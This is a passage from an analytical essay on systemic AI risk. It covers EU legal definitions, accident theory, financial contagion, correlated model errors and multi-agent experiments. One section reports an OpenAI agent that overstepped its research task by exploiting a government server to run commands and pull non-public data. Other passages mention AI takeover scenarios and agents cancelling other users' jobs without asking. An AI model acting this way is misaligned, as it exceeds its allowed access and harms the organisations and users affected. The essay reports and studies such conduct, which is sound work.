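The word "specific" is also a problem. Hacker and colleagues think it most likely means that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in other models. Falsehoods are a difficult case because they tend to become rarer as models improve. In one 2024 study they cite, GPT-3.5 had a hallucination rate of 40 per cent and the newer GPT-4 a rate of 29 per cent. A defender of the definition could reply that people are more likely to believe a better model's mistakes. But under this reading, a danger equally severe in old and new models would still not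 count. A model could also lose its systemic status because a competitor released a better one, even if the same banks and hospitals still used it.

The Act takes some account of reach. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities", but accepts significant market impact due to reach as an alternative test. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* adds that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A compute threshold is also clear and fairly easy to apply. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may want to spare small companies or concentrate on the most likely sources of trouble, but they object to putting that choice into the definition, as though less advanced models could not create systemic risk.

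Many of the risks the EU calls systemic are ones that critics of AI safety call speculative. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, guidance for model providers published in July 2025, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues cite two analyses, by Keller and co-authors and by Kutterer, which suggest that the EU uses the label more as a precaution under uncertainty than because it has identified threats to the stability of a system.

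The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, takes a different approach. It applies its systemic-risk rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the test is how many people a service reaches and not how advanced it is. Instead of defining systemic risk, it lists four groups of harm:

- illegal content
- damage to fundamental rights
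- damage to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, children and people's wellbeing

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider how their own design, including the recommendation systems that decide what each user sees, contributes to systemic risks. It addresses how risks spread among users, whereas the AI Act mostly addresses risks that pass from a model to the products built on it.

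Hacker and colleagues prefer the Digital Services Act because it can cover an old or simple system that reaches millions of people. Its weakness is that it has no core definition of systemic risk, and critics say its open list of risks leaves too much to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. A large audience also doesn't make a system fragile, since forty-five million people could use a weather app without anything important depending on it.

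### Where market concentration belongs

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It warned that finance, healthcare and other critical sectors could fail if there were a problem with one of the few models they all used. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) lists this among the report's six systemic risks, along with labour markets, the global divide in AI research, the environment, privacy and copyright.

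In the 2026 edition, the chapter on systemic risks covers only labour markets and human autonomy, or people's ability to make their own informed choices. Single points of failure are now in a chapter on risk management, as an institutional challenge. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They still warn that a fault in one model can spread through every application that depends on it, so the move is not evidence that concentration has become less dangerous.

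Oddly, the chapter on systemic risks no longer includes the problem that a banking regulator would most readily recognise as systemic. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Such deployment can change the job market without any system breaking down. They note that the EU uses the term differently, for "risks of large-scale harm".

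### Four test cases

Thousands of driverless-car crashes with unrelated causes would not meet any of the financial definitions of systemic risk. The toll could be dreadful, but the roads would stay open and the other cars would keep running. The total would also be predictable. If a million cars each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of crashing in a year, about 10,000 will crash on average, and the number will fall between 9,800 and 10,200 in roughly 95 years out of 100. Insurers can set a price for that and hospitals can plan for it. The definitions might apply if one software fault caused the crashes, because a large part of the traffic could then fail on the same afternoon.

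Suppose an AI company sends out a faulty update, and its model recommends the wrong drug doses in 3,000 hospitals on the same day. This is a common exposure, and the harm is worse than from 3,000 separate mistakes. A hospital that becomes suspicious can't get an independent second opinion from a neighbour that uses the same model, and may not even know that the neighbour uses it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes the same problem among financial firms, which can't fully observe how closely failures across their sector are correlated.

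Kaufman and Scott's definition covers the hospital case if medical care as a whole breaks down. Schwarcz's covers it more clearly if the trouble then spreads, for example because patients overwhelm the hospitals that still work. If older models are just as prone to such errors, the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and may not count as systemic under the AI Act, however many patients it harms.

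The law is much clearer about a pathogen that one person engineers with AI's help and releases. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites lower barriers to developing biological weapons as an example of systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a protein model, meets many of the Act's criteria, though it finds the law ambiguous about whether biological models are "general-purpose".

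The pathogen case only partly fits the meaning of systemic risk in finance. An epidemic spreads from person to person and could overwhelm hospitals and shut down an economy, so its effects may well be systemic. But the danger starts with one person using one model. Evaluators could in principle discover it by testing that model alone, without knowing who else used it or how those users were connected.

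Similarly, if a single AI system seized power, the breakdown would extend to the whole of society, which satisfies Kaufman and Scott's definition. The European Commission also includes unintended problems of control over autonomous models among its examples of systemic risk. But the breakdown would begin in one component. Dependence on AI might make the takeover easier, for instance if the same model already helped run the power grid and the police, but a sufficiently capable system might not need that advantage.

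"Systemic" can therefore describe where a risk comes from or how far its effects reach. The argument about interdependent institutions depends on the first sense. A takeover is systemic in the second sense, whatever its source. People who use the European definition to call AI risk "systemic rather than speculative" are therefore including the takeover scenario that the phrase was meant to exclude.

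### Systemic and speculative at once

An AI risk can be systemic, speculative, both or neither. "Systemic" describes the risk's structure, meaning what could break down and through which connections, while "speculative" describes the evidence, meaning whether anyone has observed the mechanism and the size of the harm.

| | Mechanism and size observed | Mechanism or size inferred from argument |
|---|---|---|
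| Systemic | Bank runs that spread from one bank to others, as in the 1930s | A faulty AI update misleads 3,000 hospitals; one AI system seizes power |
| Not systemic | Driverless cars crash for unrelated reasons | An AI agent hides its aims from one company for years and then robs it |

The hospital case and the takeover belong to the same category, but the evidence for the hospital case is much stronger. The CrowdStrike outage showed that one bad update can disable machines around the world within hours. Nobody has observed an AI update that misleads thousands of hospitals, and nobody knows how many patients one would harm. The outage is also an imperfect comparison, because staff notice at once when a computer won't start, while a model that recommends the wrong dose keeps running and may seem normal. For a takeover, people have observed some behaviour that might contribute to one, but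 nothing close to the event itself.

Researchers already use both "systemic" and "speculative" for the same risks. Cecchetti and colleagues are confident that their list of the sources of systemic risk is complete, but they call their list of relevant AI features "speculative and ultimately incomplete" because the technology is still developing. They are describing the list as a whole, and some entries, such as false outputs and the small number of providers, are well documented.

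They are more doubtful about AI's effects on work. They describe large shifts in jobs and in the value of education as "highly speculative now", but say these shifts could increase systemic risk by leaving more borrowers unable to repay their debts. In their chapter on systemic risks, Bengio and colleagues consider whether AI could weaken so many people's judgement that institutions would suffer, and they also call such possibilities "highly speculative".

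Calling AI risk "systemic rather than speculative" involves two claims that need separate evidence. The claim that the risk is systemic requires evidence of who relies on which models, how those users affect one another, and whether they could switch or manage without AI. The claim that it is not speculative requires records of actual failures, or measurements of how often different users go wrong together. A survey showing that most banks use the same two models would help support the first claim, but not show how often those models fail or how much damage follows. A long record of chatbot mistakes would be evidence of real failures, but not that any system was in danger.

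Better evidence can move a risk from the right-hand column to the left without changing the danger, but moving it from the top row to the bottom requires changing the system. If hospitals used models with different weaknesses, or installed updates on different days, a faulty update could still harm patients, but most hospitals would be able to keep operating and take in patients the others could not treat.

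## How failures pass between laboratories, markets, governments and infrastructure

A fault at an AI company can harm a bank or a government department only through some link between them, such as a service that both use, an unpaid debt, a loss of trust, or a decision that someone makes in response. A coupling is a link through which a failure in one part of a system changes what happens in another. It is tight when people have little time or slack to intervene, as when a payment leaves an account within a second of a faulty instruction. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one helps to cause the next.

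### Accidents that nobody foresees

The best-known theory of such accidents comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) opens with an example from everyday life. Someone with an important job interview finds that a housemate has left the coffee pot on the stove and cracked it. The person takes too long making coffee another way and, in the rush, locks the keys indoors. A friend has the spare key, the neighbour's car won't start, and the bus drivers are on strike, so every taxi is busy.

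None of these problems was serious, and the person had several backups. The backups failed together partly because two of them, the bus and the taxi, were linked in a way hardly anyone thinks about until a bus strike fills the taxis.

Perrow thought that industrial disasters often happen because a system is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't immediately see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part quickly affects others, so there is little time to fix it. A dam is tightly coupled, but simple enough for engineers to understand what is going wrong. A university is complex, but a department that gets its timetable wrong has weeks to correct it. A nuclear power station is both. Perrow argued that small failures in such a system will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw. He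 called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact. He also thought that complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need fast, drilled responses under central control, and that no organisation could do both well.

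Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run dangerous and complicated operations with very few accidents. They based this on studies of US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. On a carrier's flight deck, people follow the normal ranks when things are quiet. When aircraft are landing in quick succession, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews also train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes.

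The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses in a record that looks reliable because there has never been an accidental nuclear explosion. In October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was coming from Cuba. It was a false alarm, caused partly by a training tape meant to make the crew more reliable. Someone had been running the tape, which simulated such an attack, just as a real satellite came over the horizon. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

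Both theories are hard to refute, because Perrow's supporters can say that a complex system with no disasters just hasn't had one yet, and the other side can say that a supposedly reliable organisation that has a disaster wasn't really reliable.

Research on aircraft carriers is encouraging about what one careful organisation can do, but a carrier has one captain, one purpose and a crew that rehearses together. An AI laboratory, a bank and a ministry have different bosses and aims, and no outsider can stop what all three are doing.

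### Ten firms and one loss

Perrow's theory addresses why failures combine but gives no way to calculate how far they will spread. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi studied that question in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) and found that the pattern of debts between firms that best protects them from a small loss can be among the worst at protecting them from a large one.

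In a simplified example, ten firms can each absorb a loss of 10. A firm that loses more than 10 fails and passes the rest of its loss on to the firms it owes.

Suppose first that the firms form a ring, in which each owes money only to the next. One firm fails, owing 45. The second firm loses 45, absorbs 10, fails and passes on 35. The third, fourth and fifth firms also fail, passing on 25, 15 and 5, so four more firms have failed by the time the sixth absorbs the remaining loss.

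If the first firm instead owes the 45 in equal parts to all nine others, each loses 5 and none of them fails.

If the first firm instead owes 135, the other nine all fail in both networks, because together they can absorb only 90. In the ring, the second firm loses 135, the third 125, and so on down to the tenth, which loses 55. With the debt spread over all nine, each loses 15. But if the ten firms form two groups of five, with no debts between the groups, the first firm's failure brings down the other four in its group and leaves the second group untouched.

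| Loss passed on by the first firm | Further failures in the ring | Further failures with the loss spread over all nine | Further failures in two groups, with the loss spread inside one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 90 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 135 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

The fully connected network survives every loss up to 90 without further failures, but collapses completely above 90. A regulator who had watched it survive small losses for decades could not tell from that record where the limit was. Separating firms into small groups also carries a risk, because a loss of 45 shared among only four firms comes to 11.25 each, which is enough to bring down all four.

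In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May compared banks to species in a food web. They recommended modular networks, in which barriers between groups of banks limit how far a failure spreads. They also pointed out that trouble can spread without any bank defaulting. A struggling bank may sell assets, which lowers the value of the same assets at other banks, or it may stop lending and hoard cash.

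The ten-firm example applies only partly to AI because a software fault, unlike a financial loss, usually can't be divided. A loss of 45 shared among nine firms costs each firm 5. If a supplier sends the same bad update to nine firms, each gets the whole fault. More connections can therefore protect firms against a bad debt while exposing more of them to a faulty model.

### Operational dependence and the Medicare breach

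Around 4 or 5 am local time on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, run by a different body, and found a way to make the server carry out commands without a password. It read some internal program files and settings, retrieved public and non-public data, and created a small test file.

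OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal held non-sensitive information such as spending figures (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). In late September, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might have been compromised, but this had not been confirmed.

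A failure has now passed from a laboratory's internal work into a government system. A flaw in a public website was enough to expose the government, which had not bought the agent or given it access. Medicare did not rely on OpenAI's agent to operate, so the clearest examples of operational dependence are still cloud and software outages such as the CrowdStrike failure.

Australia depended on OpenAI for news of the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but the company did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. After a weekend, the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's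 office and the government's main cybersecurity and AI safety bodies learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

As in Perrow's bad morning, each failure was unremarkable alone. An agent without its usual safeguards encountered a flawed website, and the warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. But the coupling was loose, in that little depended on the portal, so the 83-day delay did little known harm. The same delay after a break-in at a system that pays hospitals could have done much more harm, but nobody has observed a failure spreading from an AI agent through such a system.

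### Financial exposure and the fall in AI shares

AI companies increasingly finance one another. A chip maker or cloud company invests in an AI laboratory, which promises to buy the investor's chips or cloud services. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion and the laboratory spends all of it on that company's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, though no outside customer has yet paid for any AI. If the laboratory fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a large customer. The ECB warned in its November review that such circular financing makes it hard to judge real demand.

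The AI industry is also borrowing more. *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said in a speech on 16 November that AI financing was moving from share markets to debt. The large cloud and AI infrastructure companies had issued a record amount of debt that year, and the ECB expected the big American technology companies to invest $5.5 trillion by 2030. Some of the debt is in euros, which exposes European investors directly, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

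Debt matters because it passes losses from borrowers to lenders. When a borrower can't repay, the lender takes a loss and may have debts of its own to repay, like the firms in the ring. A shareholder whose shares fall is also poorer, but can wait for them to recover.

Borrowing to buy shares creates another link. Suppose an investor holds shares worth 100, bought with a loan of 60, and the lender insists that the loan never exceed 60 per cent of the shares' value. If the shares fall by 12 per cent, they are worth 88 and the loan is too large. The investor has to sell 18 of the 88, about a fifth, and repay the lender, which leaves a loan of 42 against shares worth 70. When many investors have to do this at once, their selling pushes the price down further.

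Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), had warned about this in an August letter to G20 ministers. Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, quotes him as writing that "the issue is not simply that investors are borrowing more". He was concerned about borrowing combined with high share prices, a market dominated by a few companies, and growing cross-investment between AI companies and technology corporations. The FSB (2026) said in its press release that this "could amplify a future market correction".

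Technology shares fell that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending.

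The fall in prices, the growing debt and the cross-investment have all been observed, but the later links are mostly fears about what could happen. Vujčić warned that a sudden drop in AI assets could lead investors to pull their money out of funds, forcing the funds to sell, and that trouble in AI, government debt and investment funds could occur at the same time. On 4 December, after another day of losses, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, only 0.5 per cent below its close on 5 November. The first large fall had not led to a month of accelerating losses, although defaults could take longer than a month to appear.

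In May 2026 the ECB modelled a severe crisis in private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other non-banks. These lenders increasingly finance AI infrastructure. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Investment Boom Could Heighten Financial Risks in the Eurozone* reports estimated losses of 5 to 6 per cent of total assets for euro-area pension funds and about 4 per cent for insurers. Banks would lose little directly, partly because private credit funds have to repay them before other creditors. Although the estimates depend on the model's assumptions, they suggest that the direct damage would be painful but manageable. The ECB thought the effects on wider markets could be larger.

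### Loss of confidence

A loss of confidence can spread a failure between institutions that owe each other nothing. If an attack on one bank corrupts its records, customers of other banks may wonder whether their own balances are correct. A suspicion that their bank uses similar software is enough to cause this doubt, even without evidence of a fault there.

The other main warning in Bailey's August letter was about cyber risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his view that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of this risk and so "undermine market confidence system-wide", especially because banks rely on a few outside providers. An attack could then set off selling, which high borrowing makes worse.

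In a scenario from Britain's National Risk Register, described by Martin, a sophisticated attack on financial infrastructure overwrites the data on its hard drives, and restoring the systems could take years. People lose confidence in account balances and transaction records, and many withdraw their money, which threatens the stability of the financial system.

The early part of this chain has more support than the rest, and a bank run caused by an AI-assisted attack is still hypothetical. At the start of September, Martin wrote that software companies were issuing more security fixes but that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had recorded "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).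 The centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

The autumn share falls are better evidence for this channel than any cyberattack. Investors changed their minds about what AI companies would earn, and the share prices of a whole group of companies fell within hours. The investors may have been responding sensibly to news rather than panicking, but prices fall in much the same way in both cases.

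### Rivalry and policy response

How people respond to a failure can spread its effects further. The Medicare breach led the Australian government to set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and gave it more reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI's agent caused the breach, but a new law would also apply to competing laboratories that had nothing to do with it, and could change their costs and plans.

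This link is easy to observe, and it can make people safer. Its dangers come more from haste and poor information. The tabled messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. An early announcement could have told attackers about a flaw the agency had not yet fixed.

Investors also react to what they expect governments to do. Reuters attributed the November share falls partly to concern that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Investors sold for several reasons on the same day, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to politics.

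Competition between AI companies can also have sudden effects. On 27 January 2025, shares in the American chip maker Nvidia fell by about 17 per cent, losing nearly $600 billion in market value, though its chips worked as well as before. Investors were alarmed by a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In November 2026 the ECB again listed competition from cheaper models among the things that could bring down AI share prices, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). By then more of the industry's growth depended on borrowed money, so a similar shock could also affect lenders.

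The ECB fears another link between AI companies and governments, since both are borrowing heavily from many of the same investors. Colliander reports that this competition could raise borrowing costs or crowd out other investment. A government that pays more interest has less to spend on a rescue. This is still a forecast. Long-term interest rates have risen sharply, but inflation and existing government debt explain much of the rise.

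### Two experiments with groups of agents

Events like these are hard to learn from because nobody can rerun the summer of 2026 without the Medicare breach. Experiments can repeat a situation while changing one thing at a time. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well in groups.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model. The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and an untreated sepsis patient would die. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

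No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. The $100,000 budget covered treating at most 14 patients and discharging the other 86, so any program that stayed within it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases.

Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore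 couldn't predict a team's behaviour from how one agent behaved, or even from how a team of the same model behaved on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that somebody else will deal with a problem. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it if they did. Across the five models, a single agent scored on average about 24 points higher than a team. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points.

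That calculation can't prove that the behaviours caused the harm, relies on another AI model's reading of the transcripts, and explained much less on the news task. The researchers got stronger evidence by changing how the teams worked. Putting one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the average score by about 26 points. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements raised the gain to about 32 points. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help, and on the sepsis task neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. Sharing that responsibility does seem to work on aircraft carriers, perhaps because the crew has trained together for it.

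The agents in that study had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each worked for a different user and had to share something scarce. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared one agent that served everybody with a group in which each user had a separate agent. The agents in the group could send one another messages. For Anthropic's Opus 5, three of the settings gave these results:

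| What the users shared | Score with one agent for everyone | Score with one agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A deadline for software changes | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | 84% | 71% |

The first two scores are shares of the best possible result. The clinic score is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the group of agents did.

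The groups failed in different ways. With the shared computing budget, many agents did nothing as the group grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the meals and trips setting, someone sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of cases, but it arrived before the order was placed in only 47 to 67 per cent. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message one another.

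Paliskara and colleagues also found that simple changes helped. Clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 group's score at the clinic from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's. For the group orders, they reran failed cases. When the software blocked an agent from ordering until it had read its messages, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when rerun without this change.

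Both studies support the claim that tests of one agent can miss how a group will behave. They do not show a failure spreading from one institution to another, because both took place entirely inside small simulations. They also do not show that one agent should run everything. Competing banks won't hand their decisions to a common agent, and if they did, a fault in that agent would affect all of them.

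### Whether connections also protect

One objection is that connections also do a lot of good. They spread losses thinly, as when nine firms each lost 5 and survived, and insurance works the same way. Institutions also adapt by building up reserves, fixing flaws and changing suppliers. Listing the ways trouble could spread can make a system sound fragile even if it handles trouble every day.

The recent record supports this objection, at least in finance. In the letter that warned about AI, Bailey also noted that the financial system had continued to absorb the supply shock from the war in the Middle East, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026). The ECB considers banks well placed to absorb shocks and partly credits the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. The first sharp fall in AI shares, in November, did not bring down a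 bank.

However, firms can share losses safely only up to a limit, which is hard to find when their debts to one another are unclear. In the ten-firm example, every debt is known, so the limit can be calculated as 90. The ECB describes AI financing as opaque because the companies own parts of one another and promise to buy from and lend to one another. Reserves are also uneven. Vujčić said that banks were strong but that regulators still had few tools for managing systemic risk among investment funds and other non-banks, where much of the AI exposure is growing.

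Adaptation takes time and information, and some connections between systems allow neither. Services Australia could not fix a flaw it didn't know about. After OpenAI reported the flaw, the agency took five days to confirm it, which was fast enough for a statistics portal.

The remedies in the two experiments worked well, but the researchers found them after watching the agents fail repeatedly, and a remedy for one setting often did little in another. For example, a lead agent had helped groups share a computing budget, but putting one agent in charge of the final order made almost no difference to the group meals and trips. An institution facing a new kind of failure has to work out which remedy it needs while the failure is still spreading.

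## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A bank that doesn't want to rely on one AI model can buy several from different companies and compare their answers. This helps if one supplier has an outage or sends out a bad update, as long as the others don't run in the same cloud. It helps much less if all the models misjudge the same loans. The argument from correlated failures depends on models often making the same mistakes, in which case using models from several companies gives little protection against joint failure.

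### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers tried the same safeguard, called N-version programming, long before language models existed. Several people separately write a program to the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases.

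Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times if the failures had been independent. This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed together.

Some students made the same mistake without copying. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. The common faults occurred at both universities, so sharing a classroom doesn't explain them.

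Supporters of N-version programming blamed the shared failures on how the students had worked. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* pointed to a later NASA-led experiment that used a method close to the critics' own and also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson had never said that voting was useless. When three of their programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 700 in a million to about 40, though it would have fallen to about one if the failures had been independent.

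Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how people who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. They gave each input a difficulty, h, which is the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both fail on that input is h². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

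P(both fail) = average of h² = (average of h)² + variance of h

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1 per cent of programs fail on each easy input, half fail on each hard input, and one input in ten is hard. The average program then fails on 5.9 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.35 per cent of inputs, but they do so on 2.5 per cent, about seven times as often.

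Voting can increase the failure rate on the hardest inputs. If 60 per cent of programs fail on an input, a majority of three programs chosen at random will fail on it about 65 per cent of the time, and a larger panel will fail more often.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. The 48 programs tested were written in three programming languages with models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them. Having the programs vote in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million.

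### How many judges a panel is worth

There is a simple formula for how much a panel loses when its members' errors are correlated. Suppose that N judges each estimate something, that each judge's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the panel's average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

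Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/N

Adding judges shrinks only the last term, so the variance of the panel's average can't fall below rσ², which is r times the variance of a single judge.

The average of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

Effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

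| Correlation between judges | Three judges are worth | Ten judges are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The last two correlations come from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They simulated a market in which AI agents bet on the answers to questions and the price reflects the group's opinion. The correlation of 0.68 is for copies of the same model, so it doesn't apply to buying from different companies. Different models had a correlation of 0.40. Mixing models therefore helped, but ten different models were still equivalent to only about two independent ones. A market of ten copies of one model was right 67.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single copy.

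Begin and colleagues also found that the similarity between copies comes partly from a common training step that uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. This step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The questions were designed to catch popular misconceptions, which may have made the correlations higher than they would be on other questions.

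*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 answers are worth about as much as 1.65 independent ones.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found a still higher average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

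That figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Any two forecasters will tend to be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors will be correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. For example, if two people independently pick random numbers around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86.

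All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias. Spiro found no sign that the bias had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT's launch, but the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards that score models on multiple-choice exams, Stanford's Helm and one run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

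| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers are picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance. The chance rates differ because Helm's questions have three wrong options each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine.

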